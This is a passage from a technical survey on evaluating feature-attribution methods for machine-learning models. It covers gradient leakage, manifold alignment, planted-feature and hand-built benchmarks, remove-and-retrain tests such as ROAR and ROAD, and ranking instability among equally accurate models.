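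Srinivas and Fleuret had already noted that the logit shift does not change gradients of the loss, which is minus the log-probability. They argue that someone can manipulate these gradients too, by adding a tiny, rapid ripple such as $\epsilon \sin(mx)$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its gradient can change by 10. This argument is weaker than the one based on the logit shift, because the ripple produces a slightly different classifier, which the new gradient describes correctly. The logit shift changes the explanation while leaving the classifier exactly the same.

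There is still good reason not to read a single logit's gradient as an explanation of how a network tells classes apart. The derivation does not show how large the shared part $g$ is in practice. The usual training loss is the same for every $g$, so the size of $g$ depends on other things, such as the architecture, the starting weights and any penalties on the weights.

A recent experiment on a similar problem suggests that the size of the effect varies widely. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, studied networks that predict a direction, such as where a person is looking. These networks output a vector, and a fixed final step keeps its direction and discards its length. The experiment used artificial images in which one half determined the direction and the other half only the length, and a separate branch of the network processed each half. For directions in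 three dimensions, a version of Grad-CAM based on the raw output put 72% of its attribution on the half that could not affect the prediction. Removing the length component reduced this to less than 0.1%. But when a single network processed both halves, the corrected and uncorrected Grad-CAM maps hardly differed. The two designs also differed in depth and size, so sharing one network across both halves may not be the only cause of the different results.

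### Gradients on an uninformative block

Gradients still reflect some of the data's structure even when a better output is chosen. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the informative part of each image is known. Each image consists of a signal block and a null block, stacked vertically in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square pattern of lines in every image.

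Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions, yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues also used adversarial training, in which networks learn from inputs altered within a small limit to maximize their error. The gradients of these networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues explain this by feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they trained standard networks on images that always had the digit on top. The gradients now highlighted only the digit, even though the null block looked the same as before. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, LRP and a method that covers patches of the image all behaved like the plain gradient in both experiments. A weight-randomisation test would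 not reveal the leakage, because a gradient can change with the weights and still be spread over both blocks.

A simplified version shows why this happens. Suppose that an input has ten features. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, and all the others are 0. Both of these functions have the right sign on every input:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} x_j, \qquad h(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} s(x_j), \qquad s(t) = \begin{cases} t - 0.5 & t > 0.5 \\ t + 0.5 & t < -0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

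For an input with $x_3 = 1$, the gradient of $f$ is 1 for each of the first five features, while the gradient of $h$ is 1 for $x_3$ and 0 elsewhere. Both gradients are accurate, since raising $x_1$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the output of $f$ but not that of $h$. The output of $f$ changes because $f$ must also handle inputs whose signal is in $x_1$.

Shah and colleagues prove that standard training can lead to a function that behaves like $f$. Their theorem covers networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer and allows each feature to be a block of numbers with a little noise. If training converges, it reaches a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes. They show that for one such classifier, the gradient of the loss has the same nonzero length on every block that carries the signal in some example, and is zero on blocks that never do. The theorem concerns the loss, so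 the logit shift cannot explain the leakage. A finite network with 10,000 hidden units also gave equal weight to the first five features.

After adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 per feature, the same network highlighted only the feature that carried the signal. The example suggests that this happens because ignoring small changes in the empty positions protects the classifier and also removes the leakage from the gradient. If an attacker lowers each of the first five features by 0.35, $f$ falls from 1 to −0.75 and gives the wrong class, while $h$ falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and remains correct.

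Leakage is therefore a property of the learned function, and the gradient reflects it correctly. Shah and colleagues accept that it seems natural to read the highlighted null block as "a digit here would matter". They object that users expect an attribution to show which parts of the given image mattered, so they would conclude that the null block's pattern of lines influenced the prediction.

Later work has reproduced the leakage with integrated gradients. Yang and colleagues measured it by the average length of the attribution vector within the null block, which was 3.66 for a standard network. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports a similar value, 3.60, for a standard network with 99.2% accuracy. Adversarial training reduced the leakage less than Shah and colleagues' maps suggested. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a simple form lowered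 the value only to 3.32 and a stronger form to 2.31. Their own method, which penalises the density term $\nabla \log p_\theta(x)$, lowered it to 2.26 but reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 93.1%. The comparison is rough because the measure depends on the scale of the logits. Halving every logit would halve the measured leakage without changing which class the network predicts.

### Gradients that follow the data manifold

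A more general measure of the data's influence is how closely a gradient follows the manifold of real data. The manifold's tangent space at an image consists of the directions in which a small change keeps the image realistic. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) projected attributions onto this space and measured the projection's length as a fraction of the attribution's total length. To know the tangent space exactly, they generated 1,024-pixel images of digits with a model that has only 10 adjustable quantities. A random vector would score about $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$.

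The gradient of a standard network scored 0.31, gradient times input 0.40, and the gradient of an adversarially trained network 0.68. The tangent part made up about 10% of the squared length of the standard network's gradient and 46% of that of the adversarially trained network's gradient. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) also reports consistently low alignment for the loss gradients of standard networks.

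Training can align a linear model's gradient with the data. Suppose that $x_1 = x_2$ in every training input and the target equals their common value, so any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Each training step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so both weights change by the same amount. If they start at $(0.7, -0.1)$, they end at $(0.9, 0.1)$. The data determine the sum of the weights, but their difference of 0.8 is left over from the starting point. A slight penalty on large weights removes this difference and brings the weights almost exactly to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the gradient lies entirely along the data. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) extends this reasoning to the layers of a deep network and reports that a network's derivatives became aligned with the data's main directions during training on CIFAR-10.

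This process does not require correct labels. Bordt and colleagues found that a network trained on random labels still picked up some of the manifold's structure. With the true labels, alignment started at chance, rose quickly, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. A gradient that resembles the images may therefore reveal little about the task.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect alignment to robustness. They prove that, for very small random noise, the off-manifold share of the squared gradient equals the model's mean squared response to the off-manifold part of the noise divided by its mean squared response to all of the noise. For the weights $(0.9, 0.1)$, the share and the ratio are both 39%. They also compared the gradients of networks with $\nabla \log p(x \mid y)$, estimated by a diffusion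 model, a type of image generator. As they made the networks more robust, the two maps became more alike, until excessive robustness reduced both the similarity and the accuracy. The diffusion model's map contains no information about the classifier, so a heatmap's resemblance to it is not evidence of what the classifier uses.

Some researchers argue that the gradients of an ideal classifier show only the signal, the part of the input that carries information about the label, and leave out distractors such as an irrelevant background. This is true only if the distractor adds no information about the label once the signal is known, which their definition does not guarantee. The suppressor variable discussed earlier is a counterexample, since it counts as a distractor but the best classifier needs it.

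Bordt and colleagues regard alignment as necessary for an explanation but not sufficient, since a random vector from the tangent space looks structured but is unrelated to the model. In 600 comparisons, participants judged the more aligned of two attributions to be more structured 315 times, and the less aligned one 143 times. But one of the paper's own constructions shows that alignment is not necessary for faithfulness. The data lie on a path, half of which runs along $x_1$ and half at right angles to it, and the label is the sign of $x_1$. A perfect classifier's gradient correctly points along $x_1$ everywhere, even on the half of the path where this direction is orthogonal to the data.

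Methods that build alignment into the explainer, such as *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024), can produce clearer maps that are harder to manipulate. However, some of the structure in these maps comes from the explainer's model of the data.

When data lie on a manifold, a model can also be altered so that its gradients change but its outputs on real data do not, and using the log-probability gradient does not prevent this. In the linear example, adding $10(x_1 - x_2)$ to the output changes nothing on real data, where the two features are equal, but it changes the gradient from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(10.5, -9.5)$. If the output is the difference between two logits, the gradients of the probabilities change as well. The new gradient is still faithful to the altered function, which now responds strongly to any difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but tests on realistic inputs alone would not reveal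 that response. Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work that used this kind of manipulation to alter the explanations of trained networks, and *How to track your tangent space* (2026) applies a similar argument to the activations inside a network.

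## Tests with a known answer, and tests that retrain the model

The most direct way to check an attribution is to compare it with the right answer. Researchers have tried to create a known answer by planting an informative feature in the data and, when that proved insufficient, by designing the network as well. They can also test an attribution without a known answer by removing the features that the explainer ranks highest and measuring how far accuracy falls, either in the original model or in a new one trained without those features.

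### Planting a feature in the data

A model trained on data with a planted feature may solve the task some other way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, demonstrated this with just two training images. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other showed two round objects in a similar arrangement. The trained network classified both images correctly. It still did so when they showed it only the edge objects, but with only the central objects it did no better than guessing. A tester who counted both objects as the right answer would mark down an explainer that correctly credited the edge. (Strictly, the experiment shows that the central object is not enough for the network, not that it has no effect on the output.)

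The same problem affects many tests on graph neural networks, which make predictions from connected nodes such as the atoms of a molecule. In a common type of benchmark, experimenters generate a random graph, attach a small pattern such as a "house" made of a square and a triangle, and score explainers by whether they find the pattern. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) objects that the network may not use the pattern as the benchmark assumes. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises the reasons. A network trained to tell two patterns apart can learn to recognise only one and give the other answer whenever it is absent. A faithful explainer then has nothing to find in graphs that contain the other pattern. A network may also need only part of a pattern, such as the roof of the house, or it may have learned the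 task badly.

*DT+GNN* (2022) describes a graph network built from decision trees, so that a person can see how it reaches its answers. When trained to distinguish houses from cycles, the network learned to recognize houses and classified cycles by default, as "not houses".

An explainer can also score well on planted patterns while ignoring the network. *GraphFramEx*, a comparison of explainers for graph networks, found that personalised PageRank performed best on synthetic benchmarks. PageRank scores nodes by how easily a random walk reaches them, so it uses the graph but not the model. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) compares a network trained on clean data with one trained on data that contained a misleading pattern. The explainer PGExplainer gave similar explanations for both, centred on the planted motif. Its explanations of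 the biased network would score well against the motif, even though they don't reveal the bias.

Faber and colleagues designed three benchmarks to avoid these traps, and no explainer they tested did well on all three.

### Forcing a model to use a known feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to guarantee that a model uses a planted feature. They first weaken the link between the original features and the labels. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a model that relies only on the original features has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. They then alter the inputs according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. A model that clearly exceeds this limit must be using the watermark.

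They trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, with $r = 0.5$ and one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, added noise, a brightness change, or a hue change. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. A network that did not use the alteration would have a probability of about $10^{-44}$ of exceeding 95% accuracy on a test set of 200 images.

To score an attribution $s$, they computed the share that falls in the region $F$ where the alteration can appear:

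$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|} .$$

The region is the same for both classes, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark. Zhou and colleagues expected a share close to 100%, but none of the five explainers consistently reached that. SHAP came closest, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that random scores would have given. The explainers also tended to miss the absence of a watermark more often than its presence.

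They repeated the measurement during training. As accuracy rises, a network must be relying more on the alteration, so the share should rise too. The share rose clearly for SHAP with watermarks, but for most other combinations it rose only slightly or fluctuated.

However, a share of 100% is too strict a standard. Suppose a network computes $10w + b$, where $w$ is 1 or −1 depending on the watermark and $b$ is 1 or −1 depending on the bird. The output's sign always matches $w$, so the network is perfectly accurate, but a faithful attribution gives the watermark only 10/11, or 91%, of the credit. A network may also detect a brighter region by comparing it with the rest of the picture, which is then a suppressor variable. These effects could explain some of the missing credit, but they could hardly explain shares close to those of random scores.

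Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which some language networks use to combine the words of a text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The networks were over 97% accurate, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received an average of only 10.3% of the attention across 11 training runs. These networks mix information from neighbouring words before applying the weights, so a high weight on "beer" may reflect the article next to it. The weights may describe the calculation correctly, but a reader cannot treat them as the importance of individual words.

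### Designing the network as well

In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues removed the remaining uncertainty by setting the network's weights by hand. The main task is to identify the most common colour in an image, excluding the background. Each image contains four patches of different colours on a dark grey background with RGB value $(20, 20, 20)$.

The network is made of ordinary units. Two of its building blocks are

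$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i) - \text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so $I_N(x)$ is 1 only if $x = N$. A colour detector combines three of these:

$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big),$$

which is 1 only if the red, green and blue values all match. Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour, and the highest count determines the answer.

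The correct attribution follows from this design. Each pixel of the winning colour gets 1, each pixel of another patch colour gets −1, and the background gets 0. Zhang and colleagues compare an attribution $a$ with this truth $g$ by

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_j |a_j g_j|}{\sum_j |g_j|},$$

after scaling the attribution to lie between −1 and 1. An explainer fails if the F1 score, which combines the two, is below 0.5. They also score positive and negative attributions separately.

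| Explainer | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | finds the coloured pixels but often gives them the wrong sign |
| LIME | passes or fails depending on the software that divides the image into segments |
| Integrated gradients and occlusion | pass with the background colour as the baseline, fail with black |
| Grad-CAM and information bottleneck attribution | pass for the winning colour, though their maps are blurred |

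Zhang and colleagues gave the network extra channels that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs. Black is one of those colours, although it looks almost the same as the grey background. Integrated gradients fails with a black baseline because it attributes the effects of changing the background from black to grey to the background pixels. With the correct baseline, these pixels don't change, so their attribution is zero.

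But this also means that comparing an image with the correct baseline reveals much of the answer. An explainer that marked every pixel that differs from the background would get a perfect score when signs are ignored, without using the network. It could get the signs right too by counting the colours itself. The paper's controls, a constant map and random numbers, would not reveal this problem. A tester could detect it by changing the weights so that the network ignores one colour, then checking whether the attributions for the same images change accordingly.

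The main objection to AttributionLab is that hand-built networks are unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues reply that explainers are supposed to work on any network of a given type, so one failure refutes the general claim, though a pass proves little. The logic is sound, but users care about the networks they actually have. The colour detector is so sharp that if a pixel's red value rises by one step out of 255, the network no longer counts that pixel. At an exact match, the detector's output falls whether the value rises or falls, so its gradient is undefined and the software assigns one by convention. An explainer could fail under these conditions and still work well on trained networks. The designs also cover only convolutional and fully connected networks, not transformers.

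Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, prefers the compromise of training a simple model, such as a linear one, and reading each feature's true importance from weights that are learned rather than set by hand. But this works only for models people can already understand, and explainers may behave differently on complicated ones.

### Removing features from a fixed model

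For an ordinary trained network, a tester can replace the highest-ranked pixels with a neutral value, such as the average colour, and measure how much accuracy falls. But the altered images look unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall because the pixels mattered or because the network handles the grey patches badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on the original photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the altered photographs, but the original network could not use it.

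The true attribution is known in AttributionLab, so Zhang and colleagues could use it to check three tests that alter pixels. They ranked eight explainers by each test and by agreement with the true attribution. When the network responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, the three tests' rank correlations with the true ranking were 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65. Without these responses, the correlations rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. The figures are doubtful, because the rankings in the appendix give −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 for the first set. Either way, the tests agreed poorly with the true ranking when the altered inputs were unfamiliar to the network.

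### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the problem by retraining. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. A larger fall counts in the explainer's favour.

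They argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. They trained five networks for each setting on three collections of photographs: ImageNet, pictures of food and pictures of birds. For comparison they used a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on a model.

Removing the pixels chosen by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did less damage than removing random ones. SmoothGrad was no better. Two of its variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels that were more scattered.

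The new network has different weights from the one that the attribution explains, and it can use any information that the explainer did not remove from the input. The results therefore do not show that the gradient reflects the original model less accurately than a random ranking does.

### When one feature duplicates another

Zhou and colleagues raise this objection with an example. Let $x_1$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let $x_2$ be an exact copy, and let the label be their common value. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so the correct attribution gives all the credit to $x_1$. Removing a feature means setting it to 0.

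| Features removed | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| $x_1$ | 50% | 100% |
| $x_2$ | 100% | 100% |
| both | 50% | 50% |

Without $x_1$, the original model performs at chance. A retrained model uses $x_2$ instead and loses no accuracy, so ROAR rates the correct attribution as worthless. If we replace the model with $f = x_2$, the second and third rows of the middle column swap, but the last column stays the same. ROAR doesn't use the original model after the explainer has ranked the features. It measures how much information about the label remains in the data. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as an indicator of how well an explainer finds the key features of the dataset.

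Exact copies are rare, but inexact copies have the same effect to a lesser degree. If $x_2$ matched $x_1$ in only 90% of cases, accuracy after retraining would fall from 100% to 90%. This 10-point loss reflects the information $x_1$ adds to $x_2$ in the data, even though the original model depends entirely on $x_1$.

Hooker and colleagues try to account for redundancy by removing pixels in stages, since accuracy should fall sharply once every copy is gone. In the example, accuracy does fall sharply when both features are removed, but this does not show which of them the model used. They also advise masking, before retraining, any inputs the model is known to ignore. This would solve the problem here only if the tester already knew that the model ignores $x_2$.

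The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to defend retraining raise a related difficulty. Only the first four of 16 features carry the signal $z$:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10},$$

where $a$ is zero after its fourth entry, $\eta$ is a disturbance shared by all the features, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. When they removed the 12 features without signal first, the original linear model quickly lost accuracy, but retrained models lost none until those 12 were gone. They took this as evidence that testing without retraining gives wrong results. But the disturbance is about ten times as strong as the signal, and a model fitted to all 16 features will normally use the other 12 to cancel it. They are suppressor variables. The original model needs them, as its loss of accuracy correctly indicates, while a new model can manage with the first four.

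Retraining is therefore useful for finding out which features are hard to replace, for example when deciding which measurements to stop collecting. It cannot show which features an existing model uses.

### Information in the shape of the mask

ROAR is also a flawed measure of information in the data, because the removed pixels form a shape that a new network can learn to use. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained networks on masks that recorded only which pixels an explainer had selected. On CIFAR-10, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on the full images.

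Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after the tester has filled in the removed pixels. Mutual information, written $I$, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Rong and colleagues show that

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that the filled-in image hides.

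Suppose the task is to classify an object as being on the left or the right, and an explainer correctly selects the object. The remaining pixels contain no information about the class, so the first term is 0. The position of the mask reveals the class, so the second term is 1 bit. If the tester fills the hole with a fixed colour, the network can detect the mask and the third term is 0. The total is 1 bit, so the retrained network reaches 100% accuracy and the correct explainer gets the worst possible score. If the filling hid the mask completely, the third term would be 1 bit, the total would be 0, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

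When the tester removes the least important pixels first, high accuracy counts as good, so label information leaked through the mask raises an explainer's score. The null explainer that stores one template per label would do extremely well, because the new network could predict the label from the mask.

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. When neighbours were missing too, they solved for all the missing pixels together. They also added a little noise. They then compared the rankings of eight explainers under different versions of the test.

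| Rankings compared | Rank correlation, fixed colour | Rank correlation, neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

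Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so the resulting test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), omits it. ROAD takes 33 seconds per explainer, while ROAR takes over an hour. It also changes some conclusions. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the SmoothGrad version came last when the tester removed the most important pixels first, filled them with a fixed colour and retrained the model. It came first with the new filling. The shape of its masks may therefore explain much of its poor performance in ROAR.

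Although ROAD tests the original model, filling in removed features with realistic values brings back the problem of duplicate features. In the example, a missing $x_1$ can be restored exactly from $x_2$, so the original model stays at 100% without $x_1$, just as the retrained one does. This may partly explain why the two kinds of test agree so well. The tester has to choose between impossible inputs and shared credit, as with marginal and conditional Shapley values.

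### Solid regions and current practice

Correlated pixels also favour smooth maps, just as similar neighbouring frames may have favoured T-SHAP. On CIFAR-10, adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.89, so removing a solid region does more damage than removing the same number of scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's maps improved its ROAR result on CIFAR-10 to the level of the two best methods.

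The ICML 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias towards blurred maps. It also lists many studies that rely on ROAR, including one from 2025. The bias may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since both methods removed whole objects. Hooker and colleagues could not have detected it with their controls, which were scattered random pixels and thin edges. A solid patch in the centre of every photograph would be a better control, because it is smooth and does not depend on the model.

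*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs, which is to train a single proxy model on images with half of the pixels masked at random. The proxy learns to handle missing pixels, and because the masks are random, their shapes carry no information about the class. But the proxy is still a different model from the one being explained. In the example with two identical features, it would learn to use both, because either might be missing.

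*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) continues the work on planted answers with a benchmark for explainers of graph networks. Results in this field have been inconsistent. Chaszczewicz describes one study in which SubgraphX, an explainer designed for graphs, did best on generated data, while gradient-based methods did best on three real datasets.

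## Correlated features and agreement between retrained models

Testers also measure stability by retraining a model and checking whether the explanations agree. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on different ones, and faithful explanations should then differ, so agreement alone doesn't show that the explanations are right.

### Two accurate models that rely on different features

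Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.98. The target is the average of the two plus noise with a variance of 0.25. Consider the models

$$f_A = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad f_B = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2 .$$

The best possible model gives each feature a weight of 0.5. A model with weights $0.5+\delta$ and $0.5-\delta$ differs from it by $\delta(x_1 - x_2)$, which adds

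$$\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1 - x_2) = 2\delta^2(1-\rho)$$

to the mean squared error, where $\rho$ is the correlation. For both A and B this is only 0.0064. If the correlation were 0.5, the same weights would add 0.16, and anyone comparing the models with the best one would notice.

| Model | Mean squared error | Output at $(1,1)$ | Marginal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2564 | 1 | $(0.9, 0.1)$ |
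| B | 0.2564 | 1 | $(0.1, 0.9)$ |
| Average of A and B | 0.2500 | 1 | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |

The first two attributions describe their own models exactly, and they rank the features in opposite orders. The average attribution, $(0.5, 0.5)$, is wrong for both A and B. Raising $x_1$ by 1 raises A's output by 0.9 and B's by 0.1, but neither output rises by 0.5. The average does describe the data, in which the two features play equal parts. (Conditional Shapley values, as before, would hardly distinguish the two models.)

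The Rashomon set is the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of this set.

### How training chooses between the features

In gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, the choice between correlated features can depend on a near-tie in the first few trees. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) explain why in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. Each tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated features, it removes part of the signal they share, and the remaining errors give that feature a slight advantage in later trees. This advantage builds up over many trees.

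Caraker and colleagues ran a test with five equally important features that had a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, its SHAP attributions became more concentrated on one feature. When they divided the same number of trees among independent models and averaged the attributions, the concentration stayed flat. They call the effect a bias, and it does mislead anyone who wants to learn about the data. But a model that splits mostly on one feature does depend on it more, so the feature's larger attribution correctly describes the model.

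Neural networks can also rely on different features. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness within each group: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They compared the top features of pairs of networks that predicted the same class. Varying the starting weights generally produced the least agreement on tabular data, while agreement differed less between the three sources on images. The researchers interpret low agreement as evidence that the networks base the same prediction on different features, but not as a causal finding about how the networks work internally.

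### No single ranking can match every model

*The Attribution Impossibility*, by the same three researchers as the boosting study, turns the problem into a theorem. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as the average size of its SHAP values over a test set. The theorem concerns three properties of a feature ranking:

- It is faithful to $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
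- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

The only assumption is that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model in the class ranks $j$ above $k$ and another ranks $k$ above $j$. Under this assumption, no ranking has all three properties.

The proof is short. A complete ranking must put one of the two features, say $j$, ahead of the other, $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ ahead of $k$ for the model in which $k$ is more important, so it is not faithful to that model. In the example, any fixed order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is wrong for either A or B. The researchers also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

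The paper uses a symmetry argument to justify the assumption. Suppose that swapping features $j$ and $k$ leaves the data distribution unchanged, and that the training method treats the two features identically. Then for every model there is an equally accurate one with the two features swapped, and training is equally likely to produce either. If exact ties never occur, half of all trained models rank $j$ first and half rank $k$ first. A stable ranking always puts the same feature first, so it agrees with a randomly chosen model half the time.

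Ties within a model can only lower this figure. In the paper's simplified account of boosting, one feature in a group dominates and the others tie, so in a group of three, a given feature ranks above another in only a third of models.

The figure of one half applies when both the training data and the random seed vary. In a fixed training set, chance differences may favour one feature, and a ranking that puts it first could match well over half of the retrained models. The symmetry argument holds without correlation, although the paper lists zero correlation as an exception to the theorem. Two independent features with equal effects would swap ranks just as often, but by small margins. Correlation matters because it lets accurate models differ as much as A and B do.

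A stable ranking, by definition, stays the same when someone replaces the model, so it cannot show which of two correlated features a particular model uses. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a different limit, on explanations of a single model. For sufficiently rich classes of models, methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

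### How often the order changes

The main experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* used a dataset with 30 features, all measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours, which gives 435 pairs of features. The researchers trained 50 models with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, and counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the models reversed its usual order.

| What varied between models | Unstable pairs |
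|---|---|
| random seed and the split into training and test data | 162 (37%) |
| random seed only | 102 (23%) |

Overall importance is an average over test cases, so changing the test set can alter the ranking even if the model stays the same. The paper therefore attributes 63% of the instability to the models ($102/162 \approx 0.63$) and the rest to the test set. But each new split also changed the training data, and therefore the model, so some of the additional 60 unstable pairs may reflect real differences between models. In another of the paper's experiments, changing only which rows each model was trained on made 45 pairs unstable. Explaining the same 50 trained models on different test cases would isolate the effect of the test set.

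High correlation did not always make the order unstable. The features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, flipped 2% of the time. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, all three correlated pairs were stable because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one unstable correlated pair.

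The theory is less accurate about how unequal the credit will be. At a correlation of 0.9, its basic formula, $1/(1-\rho^2)$, implies that a boosted model will split on the dominant feature 5.3 times as often as on the others in its group. The measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

### What an average over models explains

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is called DASH. In the simplest version, the user trains about 25 models independently, averages their feature importances, and reports a tie between features whose averages are too close to separate. The full procedure starts with 200 models that have varied settings, keeps those that are nearly as accurate as the best, and selects up to 30 that differ most in how they use the features. On the tumour data, this raised the stability of the ranking from 0.38 for the usual single best model to 0.93. Retraining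 with new seeds and averaging achieved most of that gain, reaching about 0.86.

The case for averaging is that a ranking from one model may not be reproducible. Several published studies have ranked the tumour features using a single model, and another group could easily get a different order by retraining it. DASH discards only the part of the ranking that would change on retraining, and it makes the order of clearly different features more reliable. A scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about cancer gains more from this than they lose.

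It is a poor trade for someone who needs to understand the model in use. *The Attribution Impossibility* states that DASH explains what a class of models tends to learn, and for debugging a deployed model it recommends single-model SHAP values with a warning about instability. But it also recommends DASH for telling applicants why a lender refused them credit. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants in a simulation, the top reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the researchers consulted. Averaging removed the disagreement, but only one model makes the decision. If that model is A, a notice that names both features as joint reasons overstates the role of $x_2$.

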